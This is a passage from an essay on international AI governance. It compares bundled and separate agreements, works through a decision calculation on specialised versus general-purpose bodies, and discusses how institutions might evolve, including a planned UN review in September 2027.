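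Barrett's advice on climate treaties, by contrast, favors separate agreements, because a package can fail over its hardest part. If A and B can't agree on inspections, they may lose the research too. Governments could reduce this risk by starting with the parts that work on their own, such as incident reporting, and saving the package for measures that one side would otherwise refuse.

The other argument is that the diagnosis may be wrong. Suppose a specialised body would remove 80 per cent of a danger if governments have identified the right rule but only 10 per cent if they haven't, and a general-purpose body would remove 50 per cent either way. The specialised body is the better choice only if governments are more than 57 per cent sure of the rule. If the wrong rule would instead increase the danger by 20 per cent, they need to be more than 70 per cent sure.

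Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, so it makes sense to help a careless developer that is behind, perhaps with computing power for safety work. If everyone's safety depends on the leader instead, the same help could shrink the leader's margin and make it hurry. Few people could claim to be 70 per cent sure which rule governs loss of control. They can be much surer that the benefits of incident reports add up and that testers benefit from common methods, so specialised bodies are a safer choice for those tasks.

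Ho and colleagues expect some functions to combine naturally. For example, a commission that reviews research could begin to fund it, or a research project could begin to publish reviews. An institution can also correct early mistakes if its founders plan for them. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of the UN panel and the Dialogue during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.
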